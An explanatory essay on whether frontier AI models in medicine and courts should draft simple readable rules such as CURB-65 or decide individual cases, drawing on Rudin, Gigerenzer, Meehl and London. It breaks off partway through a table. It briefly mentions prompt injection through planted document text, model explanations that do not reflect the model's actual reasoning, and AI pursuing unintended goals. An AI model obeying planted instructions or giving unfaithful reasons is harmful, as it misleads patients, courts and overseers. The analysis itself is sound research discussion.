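# Should high-stakes deployments use frontier AI models to design simple rules rather than to decide cases?

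## Designing a rule and deciding a case

An emergency department can use a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) in two ways to help with pneumonia patients. Doctors can give the model each patient's record on arrival and ask whether the patient should go home, to a ward or to intensive care. Or the department can use the model once, months earlier, to help write a simple rule, meaning a decision procedure short enough for a person to read in full and apply by hand. Here the rule would be a short score, which doctors examine, adopt and then work out themselves at the bedside with no model running. Courts deciding whom to release before trial and public agencies deciding which cases to investigate have the same choice.

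Researchers are working on both uses of language models. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that recommends drugs and doses for individual hospital patients with pneumonia. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system in which language models propose the lines of a clinical checklist. Pneumonia is a convenient first example because doctors already use simple rules for it. Most major international guidelines base the choice of where to treat a patient on a severity score together with clinical judgement, according to *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

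### Three kinds of simple rule

CURB-65 is a points score, a simple rule that adds whole-number points for a few facts and compares the total with a threshold. The letters stand for confusion, urea, respiratory rate and blood pressure, and 65 is an age. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends the score for adults in hospital who caught pneumonia outside hospital. Our example is an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman with a fever, a cough and an X-ray that shows pneumonia.

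| Item | One point if | The patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | mental test score of 8 or less, or new disorientation | 10 out of 10, knows where she is | 0 |
| Urea in the blood | over 7 mmol/litre | 9.1 | 1 |
| Respiratory rate | 30 breaths a minute or more | 26 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | systolic under 90, or diastolic 60 or less | 108/58 | 1 |
| Age | 65 or more | 71 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 |

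A score of three or more means a risk of death above 15%, and NICE advises doctors to consider inpatient care, with referral to critical care where appropriate. If her urea had been 6.9, she would have scored two, which means a risk between 3% and 15% and a wider set of options, including hospital care at home. At a score of zero or one, the risk is under 3% and doctors usually discharge the patient.

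The sum leaves out information. Her breathing rate of 26 a minute is faster than normal but scores no points, while a diastolic pressure of 58 scores the same as one of 40. Some of the loss is deliberate. The researchers who developed CURB-65, using data on 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands, found that low albumin in the blood also predicted death, but they left it out because many hospitals could not get the test done out of hours. NICE recommends a version without urea for general practitioners, who have no laboratory at hand.

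A score can give some factors more points than others. The Pneumonia Severity Index, an older American score, does this with vital signs, other illnesses and laboratory values, and takes several minutes to work out by hand. CURB-65 is easier to calculate and predicts outcomes such as death in hospital about as well, according to *Improving Discrimination in Predicting Level of Care Needed for Patients Admitted* (2025). But the article also notes that hospital computers could now calculate scores with far more variables than anyone would add up on paper.

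A checklist is simpler still. It counts how many of M yes-or-no conditions hold, and the user acts if at least N do. (CURB-65 with a single cut-off at three works as a 3-of-5 checklist, since all its points are equal.) NICE has a 2-of-7 checklist for discharge. It advises doctors not to routinely discharge a pneumonia patient who has had two or more of these in the past 24 hours: a temperature above 37.5°C, 24 or more breaths a minute, a heart rate above 100, systolic blood pressure of 90 or less, oxygen saturation under 90% on room air (or below the patient's usual level), an abnormal mental state, and inability to eat without help. If the 71-year-old woman has a temperature of 37.8°C on her fourth day and nothing else on the list, she meets only one condition and can still be discharged under the checklist. If her heart rate is also 104, she meets two and should not routinely be discharged.

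Even a rule this short is worth reading closely. AgentScore produced a four-line checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, which classes a patient as high-risk at two points. One line gives a point if a standard measure of lung function is at or below 50% of the predicted value, and another gives a point if the same measure is at or below 30%. A patient at 28% is therefore classed as high-risk on lung function alone. Anyone can work out by hand that very poor lung function counts double, even though the weights look equal.

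The third form is the decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A US government page, *Figure 1. Algorithm for Prediction Model (Text Version)*, gives a tree for pneumonia with three questions: whether the patient is over 50, whether the patient has a history of any of certain other illnesses, and whether a physical examination finds any of certain abnormalities. If all three answers are no, the patient is in the lowest risk class. Any yes sends the patient to a fuller scoring system. A healthy man of 34 with a normal examination is classified after three questions, without a blood test. The woman of 71 goes to the scoring system after the first question.

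### What separates the two uses

In rule design, a model proposes a simple rule before deployment, and people then adopt and apply it without the model. In case decision, a model judges each person or event during deployment.

One difference is when the model runs. A model that designs a rule, such as a score for a hospital, runs only during the design project, and the hospital can keep using the score for years after the maker withdraws the model. A model that decides cases runs every time a patient comes in, so the hospital depends on it staying available and continuing to behave as it did when the hospital tested it.

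A model that designs a rule also works from different information than one that decides a case. It has medical knowledge and data on past patients, but nothing on the 71-year-old woman, who has not yet fallen ill. In AgentScore, even the past data are used mostly outside the model. The language models suggest candidate lines for the rule (a threshold, a ratio of two measurements, a change over time), and a fixed program tests each one against patient data and accepts or rejects it. A model that decides the woman's case can use her whole record, including a nurse's note that she lives alone up three flights of stairs, which CURB-65 does not score.

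People can read all of CURB-65 before anyone uses it and work out what score it will give any patient. If a model decides cases instead, they can test it on old records to learn how often it errs. But they cannot work out in advance what it will recommend for the next patient, and any explanation comes with the recommendation or after it.

Last, the two approaches differ in who applies the result. With a rule, a doctor or nurse works out the score. In case decision, the model produces the recommendation, and a person may or may not review it before it affects the patient's care. A person who reviews it can override it, which means deciding differently from what the rule or model recommends. Doctors can override scores too, and NICE expects them to, since it tells them to use CURB-65 together with their own judgement.

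Some arrangements fall between designing a rule and deciding a case. For example, a model might read the ward notes to determine whether a patient is newly confused, and a fixed score would then add that finding to the others. People can inspect the score, but not how the model read the notes. Hospitals and courts also use complex models, which are statistical or machine-learning models too large for a person to follow, such as a neural network trained on one hospital's records. These are not frontier models, but much of the evidence on what is lost by keeping rules simple comes from comparing simple rules with them.

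### Measuring how well a rule predicts

Most of those comparisons use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose that of five past patients, two died, with scores of 4 and 2, and three survived, with scores of 0, 1 and 3. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and the patient who died has the higher score in all but the 2 against the 3. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A tied pair counts as half, and a score with only six possible values produces many ties.

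To decide whom to admit, the department needs a threshold as well as a ranking. It admits patients who score at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 3, it admits the patients with scores of 4 and 3. The patient with a 3 survived and is a false positive, meaning that the rule flagged an event that did not happen. The patient with a 2 died and is a false negative, an event that the rule missed. Lowering the threshold to 2 removes the false negative but leaves the false positive, while raising it to 4 removes the false positive but leaves the false negative. The AUROC is 0.83 at all three thresholds.

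No AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Surgeons use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery, often with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a real cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the right threshold anywhere from 5% (up to nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (up to three for every two cancers). They disagree about how bad each error is, and a model that ranked tumours by risk more accurately would not settle that disagreement.

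Which of two rules is better can depend on the stakes. Imagine 100 women, ten of whom have cancer. Rule A finds nine of the cancers and raises 18 false alarms, so it makes 19 mistakes. Rule B finds seven and raises three, so it makes six. If finding one cancer is worth nine false alarms, A is still slightly better, because it scores 9 − 18/9 = 7 and B scores 7 − 3/9, or about 6.7. If finding one cancer is worth only one and a half false alarms, B scores 7 − 2 = 5 and A scores 9 − 12 = −3, which is worse than flagging no one, which scores 0. Statisticians call this score, divided by the number of patients, net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report such a measure alongside AUROC.

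They also recommend checking calibration, which is whether the estimated risks match what happens. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but would put even a woman who almost certainly has cancer below the 10% threshold.

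Even a good prediction may not be the one the doctor needs. CURB-65 predicts death, while the doctor wants to know whether this patient would do better in hospital. A patient who cannot take medicines by mouth may have a risk score of zero, yet NICE advises considering hospital or a specialist's advice for them.

All these numbers also depend on whose records they come from. External validation means testing a rule on data from a place or period not used to build it. Tagore, Kanjolia and colleagues (2026), in *CURB-65 for community-acquired pneumonia severity using severity index*, compared the two pneumonia scores on 320 patients and found an AUROC for death of 0.79 for CURB-65 and 0.84 for the Pneumonia Severity Index. That gap is wider than the usual verdict of "about as well" suggests, though the sample is small. Complex models also need external validation. The 2026 review *Artificial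 Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* lists a neural network for chest X-rays, developed on 7,105 patients, with an AUROC of 0.83. The network outperformed CURB-65 on 947 later patients, but its estimated risks were poorly calibrated on two outside groups of 467 and 381 patients.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. For example, if the best possible checklist is right about 80 people in 100, and one fewer counts as about equal, the set contains every checklist that is right about at least 79. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trace the name to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. The set can be large. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*,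 looked for small decision trees that reproduce the bail rulings of individual magistrates in Texas, and found 1,188 that did about equally well for one magistrate.

Equally accurate rules can treat the same person differently. Two checklists that are each wrong about 20 people in 100 could disagree about as many as 40, since they may be wrong about entirely different people. In Catalan prison data, Singh and Castillo found that equally good scores disagreed much less than this worst case. Still, whoever picks one of several equally accurate rules is also picking which people it gets wrong.

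### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when a legal command gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator settles that of a standard afterwards, when deciding a case. "Admit every patient with three points or more" is a rule. "Admit patients who need hospital care" is a standard, because someone still has to work out what "need" means for the 71-year-old woman.

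Kaplow compares rules and standards largely by the effort they require. Rules usually take more effort to create, and standards take more to interpret and apply. A rule that takes 500 hours to write and saves half an hour per case makes up that time after 1,000 cases. Rules have another advantage when people can easily find out how they apply, because people can then adjust their conduct beforehand. But rules work less well near their cutoffs. For example, a fit 66-year-old gets the age point in CURB-65 and a frail 64-year-old does not. Manchanda and colleagues see the same tradeoff in the dispute over algorithms in court, where one side values consistency and the other fears that individual circumstances will be ignored.

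Kaplow also distinguishes when a command's content is set from how complex that content is. A tax code can be fixed in advance and still be very complicated, while "drive with care" is short but leaves almost all of its content to be decided in each case. Complex models fit awkwardly into this scheme. Their developers fix them before the case, as with a rule, but nobody can look up beforehand how they will treat a given patient, so much of the benefit of advance notice is lost. A frontier model told to admit patients who need hospital care is closer to a judge applying a standard, since it interprets "need" case by case.

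Frontier models could make rules cheaper to write, by drafting and testing scores, and standards cheaper to apply, by going through a full record in seconds. A large number of cases used to be a strong reason to prefer a rule, but that reason is weaker if judging each case separately costs almost nothing. The choice then depends more on which use of the models leads to fewer serious errors and on whether people can find those errors in time.

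## The case for having models design rules

The argument for having frontier models design rules rather than decide individual cases can rest on four premises. For many high-stakes predictions, a simple rule loses little accuracy. People can read and test a fixed rule in full before it affects anyone. Taking the model out of daily use prevents the failures it would have there. And a person affected by the rule can see which fact counted and contest it.

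The premises about accuracy and about failures in daily use are empirical, and they may hold for one task but not another. The premise about contesting decisions is mainly about justice, since a court may owe a defendant reasons he can check even if it would make slightly fewer mistakes without them. The premise about reading the rule beforehand is partly empirical, because it matters whether reviewers actually find errors, and partly about justice, because many people think a public body should disclose in advance its grounds for locking someone up. Someone who cares only about the number of errors should therefore drop the argument wherever the rule is clearly less accurate, but someone who also cares about reasons has to say how many extra errors they would accept to get them.

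### Why a short rule might lose little accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of the accuracy premise. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to understand. Her claim mainly concerns tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests. On such data, neural networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler models once analysts have prepared the data well.

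Rudin came to this view while working with Con Edison to predict which manholes in New York City's power grid needed repair. The records included barely readable repair tickets and cable records from the nineteenth century. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls starting with a black-box model, which recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models that the company's engineers could read, and the engineers pointed out mistakes in both the models and the data. Accuracy rose well above what the black-box models had reached.

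The 2018 paper reports that the methods differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, and that the large gains came from correcting the data and dropping false assumptions. So the simple models helped mostly because people could question them. A complex model refitted to the corrected data might have done as well. Rudin reports that the most accurate models the team found were simple, which suggests otherwise, but this is one participant's account of one project.

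Rudin also has a theoretical argument, based on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that predict about as well as the best one. If two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, no model can get both right. That noise limits how accurate any model can be and makes good models hard to tell apart, so the set includes many different models. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a model short enough to read. In 2018 Rudin offered this as a theory that still needed support. In 2026 she told AIhub that she and her collaborators had proved several results of this kind under very general conditions.

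But how random an outcome looks depends on the information the model has. Whether the 71-year-old woman will manage at home looks largely like chance if the model has only the five CURB-65 items, but less so if it also has the nurse's note about her stairs. Rudin's argument compares models that use the same input variables, so it does not cover the effect of adding information like the note.

Her definition of an interpretable model also includes more than rules people can apply by hand. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she says the trade-off generally disappears if "simple" covers carefully optimised decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each factor. An additive model won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Few loan officers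 could work out such curves on paper, but her group also matched the contest's black boxes with points scores that fit on one slide, according to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), INFORMS's report of her April keynote that year.

### Simple rules when conditions change

Another argument for simple rules comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose "stable-world principle" (*Psychological AI*, 2023) holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, such as chess. Where conditions can change unexpectedly, a complex model may learn patterns that stop holding, while a simple rule relies on fewer patterns that could fail.

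Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related visits to doctors from what people typed into the search engine. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries. The model had learned that flu comes in winter, so it underestimated visits for months after swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks. He compares the model with a rule that takes the share of visits that were flu-related in the most recent week and uses it as the estimate for this week. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 9%, compared with 20% for Google's model.

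Google Flu Trends was a weak benchmark, but Gigerenzer also cites later comparisons with better models. None of them was more accurate than the one-number rule for predictions one or two weeks ahead, though a neural network was the most accurate at three or four weeks.

The flu rule takes in a new figure every week, so it adjusts quickly when a new virus arrives, while CURB-65's printed thresholds stay fixed until someone revises them. Gigerenzer's evidence supports using rules with few parts more than it supports leaving a rule unchanged for years. In El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, he extends the principle to large language models. The flu case can't support that extension, because Google's model saw only search counts, whereas a frontier model could read a news report that a new virus was spreading.

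### Checking, running and contesting a rule

Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images. The word refers to the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the lungs. If a points score gave a point for "portable", a doctor reading it would probably notice the mistake and remove it.

Reading a rule can also reveal contestable choices as well as mistakes. Rudin prints a rule for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Florida. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule therefore predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no past offences but not for a 20-year-old woman with the same record. Sex is often a protected attribute, meaning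 a trait that should not affect the decision under the law or the requirements of the task. Anyone who reads the rule can find this problem in a minute, without data, and a legislature can decide whether to accept it before the rule is applied to a defendant.

A model that decides cases can explain itself, but its explanations may not reflect how it reached its decisions. Rudin makes this argument about explanations that come from a second, simpler model. If such an explanation agrees with the model it explains 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader cannot tell which. Even one that always agrees may cite the wrong facts. A model that uses only age and criminal record could be given the explanation "because he is black", since both are correlated with race in the data. A frontier model writes its own reasons, but those reasons also need not match the computation that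 produced the decision.

Taking the model out of daily use avoids some familiar weaknesses. A language model can give different answers when it reads the same record twice. Its supplier can update it without telling the hospital. Someone can plant a sentence in a document that the model then treats as an instruction. A printed score has none of these weaknesses, although a tired doctor can still add it up wrongly.

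Rudin's closest evidence on this point is about typing errors. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Two people with the same history can therefore get different decisions by chance. This counts against long forms more than against frontier models, which could read the existing file without anyone filling in a form.

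A weakness of fixed rules is that people who know them can adjust what they report. Rudin replies that if people can game a measure, its designers probably chose it badly. Improving a credit score, for example, should mean becoming a safer borrower. That reply works better for credit than for detecting benefit fraud, where cheats can learn from a published rule which figure to stay under.

Simple rules make it easier to contest a decision based on wrong data. Gigerenzer describes a points score for whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. It gives one point for an age from 31 to 50, two points for one earlier failure to appear and three for two or more, and it recommends release below 3.5. A man of 35 with two recorded failures scores four, so the rule does not recommend release. His lawyer can see which records to check, and if the lawyer shows that one was a clerical error, the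 score drops to three and the recommendation becomes release. Rudin gives a similar example in Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, in which a readable model lets a rejected loan applicant discover that the lender used wrong data and have it corrected.

A visible rule also helps the person deciding whether to override it. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who can see how the score is calculated would know to consider the charge separately. Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if the company disclosed it, so publication alone might solve much of the problem. Publishing a frontier model's billions of parameters would not help a defendant in the same way.

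### Making interpretable models a legal requirement

Some supporters of this view want to put it into law. In a 2018 paper, Rudin considers a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker version that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies away from work that would benefit society.

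*The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) puts the burden on the government in criminal cases. Garrett and Rudin want a presumption in favour of AI that judges, lawyers and jurors can fully understand, unless there is strong evidence against it, but they do not assume that courts should use AI at all. Their *Letter to White House* says that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency. The ban does not depend on so strong a claim, because it applies only where performance is equal.

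"Equal" is hard to define, however. The better of two models can depend on the measure, so a company could often choose one on which its black box scores higher. And if the black box really is slightly better, the ban does not apply. The reporting duty is more useful in that case, because a court or hospital can see how much accuracy it would give up without the black box.

Simple rules are also hard to sell. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who points out that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public.

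Another obstacle is the effort of designing a rule. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a points score by adding and removing variables by hand, and many organisations have no one trained to do this. The argument for simple rules predates frontier models, but they could strengthen it by reducing this work. Specialised algorithms already search for rules quickly once someone has supplied the possible conditions, and CORELS found its three-line rule in under a minute. A frontier model can help supply those conditions, as the language models in AgentScore do.

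Rudin told AIhub that black boxes are fine where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a medical scan. She also said that nobody yet knows what it would mean for a large language model to be interpretable. On that view, a frontier model is a poor choice for deciding bail, but it could draft a bail rule, provided that people can check the draft.

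### Microscope AI

A related idea comes from researchers who worry that very capable AI systems might act in pursuit of goals nobody intended. They have looked for ways to benefit from what a model has learned without letting it act in the world. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes one such approach, called "microscope AI". Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who at the time led an OpenAI team studying what happens inside neural networks.

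Developers would first train a network to predict something from a large body of data. Researchers would then work out what the network had learned about the world, using interpretability tools to find what each of its parts responds to. People would use those findings to decide what to do. Olah contrasts this with the ordinary use of Google Translate, where a user enters a sentence and gets a translation. Examining the network would instead let the user see all the knowledge of language it has picked up.

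Rudin's group has done something similar on a small scale. A widely used black-box model could predict breast cancer from mammograms years ahead, but doctors did not know how. The group found that the model relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which nobody had recognised as a warning sign. They then built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and INFORMS reports that it performed nearly as well. It still needs a computer to read the images, but doctors can now look for the asymmetry themselves.

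Asking a frontier model to write a checklist is closer to using Google Translate, because people can inspect every line of the model's output but can't see why it chose that checklist from the many that would have predicted about as well. Microscope AI would in principle let them find out why, but it needs much better tools for looking inside the model.

Olah doubted the idea because he thought AI systems that act for themselves would probably outcompete microscopes. He put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before deployment. Hubinger thought microscopes might be enough for a while if the leading group of developers were far ahead of the next. Olah also expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer, and then harder again as they moved on to concepts that are clear but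 alien to people. Even a readable account of a whole network might be as long as the Linux kernel's source code, so people could study it but couldn't apply it at a bedside.

### Imitative generalisation

Paul Christiano proposed searching directly for something people can read, instead of looking inside a network. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Her example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky stands on snow, and a second, unlabelled set in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on the first set may learn to label a photo "husky" when its lower half has white pixels, which works on the first set but fails for huskies on grass.

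The scheme looks for written instructions, called z, that get the highest value of

log prior(z) + the sum, over all labelled photos, of log P(label | photo, z).

The prior is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any labels. The other term measures how well a person following the instructions would predict the known labels. Asking people about every candidate would take too long, so the search uses two models trained to imitate their answers.

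Suppose people give a probability of 1 in 100 to "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and 1 in a million to the instruction about white pixels, and that either instruction leads a person to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 50 photos. In base-10 logarithms, the photos add −2.3 to each instruction's total. The totals are −4.3 and −8.3, so the sensible instruction scores higher even though both fit the photos equally well. A doctor who crosses out "portable" makes the same kind of judgement. A true but surprising instruction also starts with a lower score, but it can still end with the higher total if it fits the labels much better.

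People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and another model learns to imitate them and labels the rest. So a model still handles individual cases in the full scheme, although it imitates people following instructions they can read. A hospital with a points score could leave out the imitating model and have its doctors apply the score.

Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is difficult, and using words to teach someone to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing them examples. Her biggest concern is that some knowledge may not fit into a text of any reasonable length. Writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an enormous text, and it is even less clear how to write instructions about protein folding that a person could understand.

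She suggests keeping a network and attaching notes to its parts, such as "this part detects floppy ears". A person could then reason about ears and tails without working through the pixels. But someone has to check that the notes are right, since a snow detector labeled "husky" would fit the first set of photos just as well.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), which presents a language-model system that describes patterns in tables of data in plain language, raises the same worry. It accepts that a short description may fail when the useful information is spread over hundreds of weak, interacting factors, and that a specialised model that need not be put into words may then predict better. Images are harder still, and the system does not handle them directly. CURB-65 applies only after someone has diagnosed pneumonia, often with an X-ray, and reading the X-ray is much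 harder to reduce to a few lines than the score is.

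## The case for letting models decide cases

People who would rather have a frontier model judge each case think that most high-stakes decisions, like reading X-rays, depend on more facts than a short rule can include. They also argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation and that simple rules can be unfair. Most of these arguments predate frontier models, and some apply to them better than others do.

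### Facts that nobody listed

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in a 1954 book that compared statistical formulas with clinicians' judgement. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now drop the prediction. Whoever wrote the formula made no mistake, since broken legs are too rare to include in it.

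Many rare facts about a patient can make a simple medical score misleading. A man of 34 with pneumonia could score zero on CURB-65 two weeks after starting chemotherapy, because none of its five items concerns the immune system. Each such fact is rare, but if fifty of them each apply to one patient in 200, independently of one another, about 22 patients in 100 have at least one. Adding a line for each of the fifty would mean the score was no longer short.

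This argument is stronger for frontier models than for the complex models Rudin criticises. A random forest trained on hospital records uses a fixed set of columns, so, like a checklist, it misses any fact outside them. A frontier model can read about the chemotherapy in a referral letter and has enough general knowledge to infer why it matters.

Meehl himself supplied much of the reply, because he thought people should seldom overrule a formula. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 out of 100 right. Someone who reverses 20 of them at random will spoil about 16 correct predictions and fix about four, leaving about 68 right. Reversals help only if more than half of them are right, and people seem to see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, where he reports that at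 most 5% of 136 studies favoured clinicians' informal judgement over the statistical method.

Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had objected to applying group figures to individuals. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right, because other facts about that person may raise or lower the chance. But anyone who acts on those facts still has to judge them well enough to predict better than the formula does.

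Meehl's studies tested people, so they don't show whether a frontier model is better than people at telling real exceptions from false ones. They do weaken one defence of simple rules, that the doctor applying the score can handle the exceptions. The doctor would probably know about the chemotherapy, but would also be tempted to override the score for many patients whose circumstances only seem special.

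### Information that does not fit on a list

Someone could write down "started chemotherapy" as an item, but much of what a doctor learns from a scan or a conversation is harder to put into words. A doctor talking to the 71-year-old woman can hear whether she has to stop for breath mid-sentence, and may notice that her answers are slower than they were that morning.

A score treats everyone with the same total alike, even if other information shows that their risks differ. Suppose 100 patients have a CURB-65 score of two, and ten of them will die without closer monitoring. A hospital department can monitor 20 of the 100. If it picks 20 at random, it will on average include two of the ten. But suppose 20 of the patients have a pattern on their X-rays that raises their risk to 30%, while the other 80 have a risk of 5%. If a model recognises the pattern, the department can monitor those 20 patients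 and on average include six of the ten.

Complex models have had their clearest advantage on images. In an interview with The Edge Malaysia (2021), the business-school professor Theodoros Evgeniou said black boxes were by far the most accurate AI models for medical imaging. He also said the gap tended to be small on less complex data, which is close to Rudin's view of tables, so this argument is much stronger for scans than for tables. With frontier models, the argument also covers free text and conversation, which earlier image networks could not use.

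More information also includes details that should not affect the decision. If a tired nurse writes that a patient is "difficult", a model may give the patient's complaints less weight. A model can guess a defendant's race from the names and addresses in a court file, even if the court has removed the entry for race. A three-line rule uses none of this information.

Rule designers can also recover some of the information a list leaves out. Once someone can name a useful fact, designers can add it to the list, as with the difference between left and right breasts that Rudin's group found in mammograms. If nobody can name the pattern, a hospital has to use a model on each case or go without the information.

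### Accuracy without explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should not give up accuracy to get models people can understand. He starts with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand most of the causes involved, but doctors often lack that kind of understanding. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood after half a century of using it.

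London also thinks medical theories are often less reliable than the results of tests. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though researchers had reasons to expect them to work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them, but they developed more lung cancer than the control group.

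London says that a doctor's judgement is opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a drug trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment from experience and may be unable to say exactly how. If we accept this from doctors, it is odd to forbid it in a model that makes fewer mistakes. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate models leave some diseases undiagnosed.

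He thinks doctors should have evidence that a model is accurate. In his view, regulators should approve each model only for particular tasks, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers should test it on varied data and then compare it with standard care in trials that follow new patients, and hospitals should keep checking it once it is in use.

The hardest case for London concerns pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about patients' risk under the usual care,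 since asthmatic patients who got that care did die less often. The mistake would be to use its predictions to decide who needs that care. He adds that a readable model can encourage this mistake, because people treat the associations they read in it as causes.

London is right that the network was trained on a different question, but the example also shows why a readable rule is useful. A prediction of low risk for asthmatic patients is correct on past records, so testing on those records would not reveal the problem. A trial with new patients could reveal it, but perhaps after doctors had sent some asthmatic patients home. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for lower risk could object before the trial began.

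The comparison with drugs is also weaker for frontier models. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, so a trial of aspirin is good evidence about the next tablet. A trial of a frontier model is evidence about one version, given one set of instructions, and the supplier may withdraw that version within a year. A hospital that accepted London's conditions might have to repeat the trial each time a version was withdrawn.

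How much explanation a model needs may depend on how much it does by itself. The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* calls the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but does not treat them as ruling out every medical tool that lacks an explanation. London's argument is about medicine, where doctor and patient mostly want the same result. A patient who takes lithium to stabilize their mood may not care how the drug works, but a defendant in jail may well want the court's reasons.

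### When simplicity is unfair

Supporters of simple rules often argue that such rules are fairer, because anyone can check a short rule for bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, accept that this may help, but they prove that simplifying a rule can also make it less fair. They imagine an institution, such as a college, that ranks applicants and admits as many as it has room for. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group and has a true value, such as their chance of graduating.

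The proof assumes that two applicants with the same full record have the same true value, whichever group they belong to. It also assumes that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with every increase in true value. A technical assumption rules out averages that are equal by coincidence. A simple rule uses some facts, ignores the rest and gives everyone who matches on the facts it uses the same score, the average of their true values. To count as simple, the rule must also group together at least some people whose true values differ. Rules that ignore a variable do this, and so do most short decision trees.

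One of their examples is a college that stops reading essays. The numbers here are invented, with 100 applicants in each group.

| Grades | Essay | Chance of graduating | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90% | 40 | 20 |
| Strong | Weak | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 30% | 20 | 25 |
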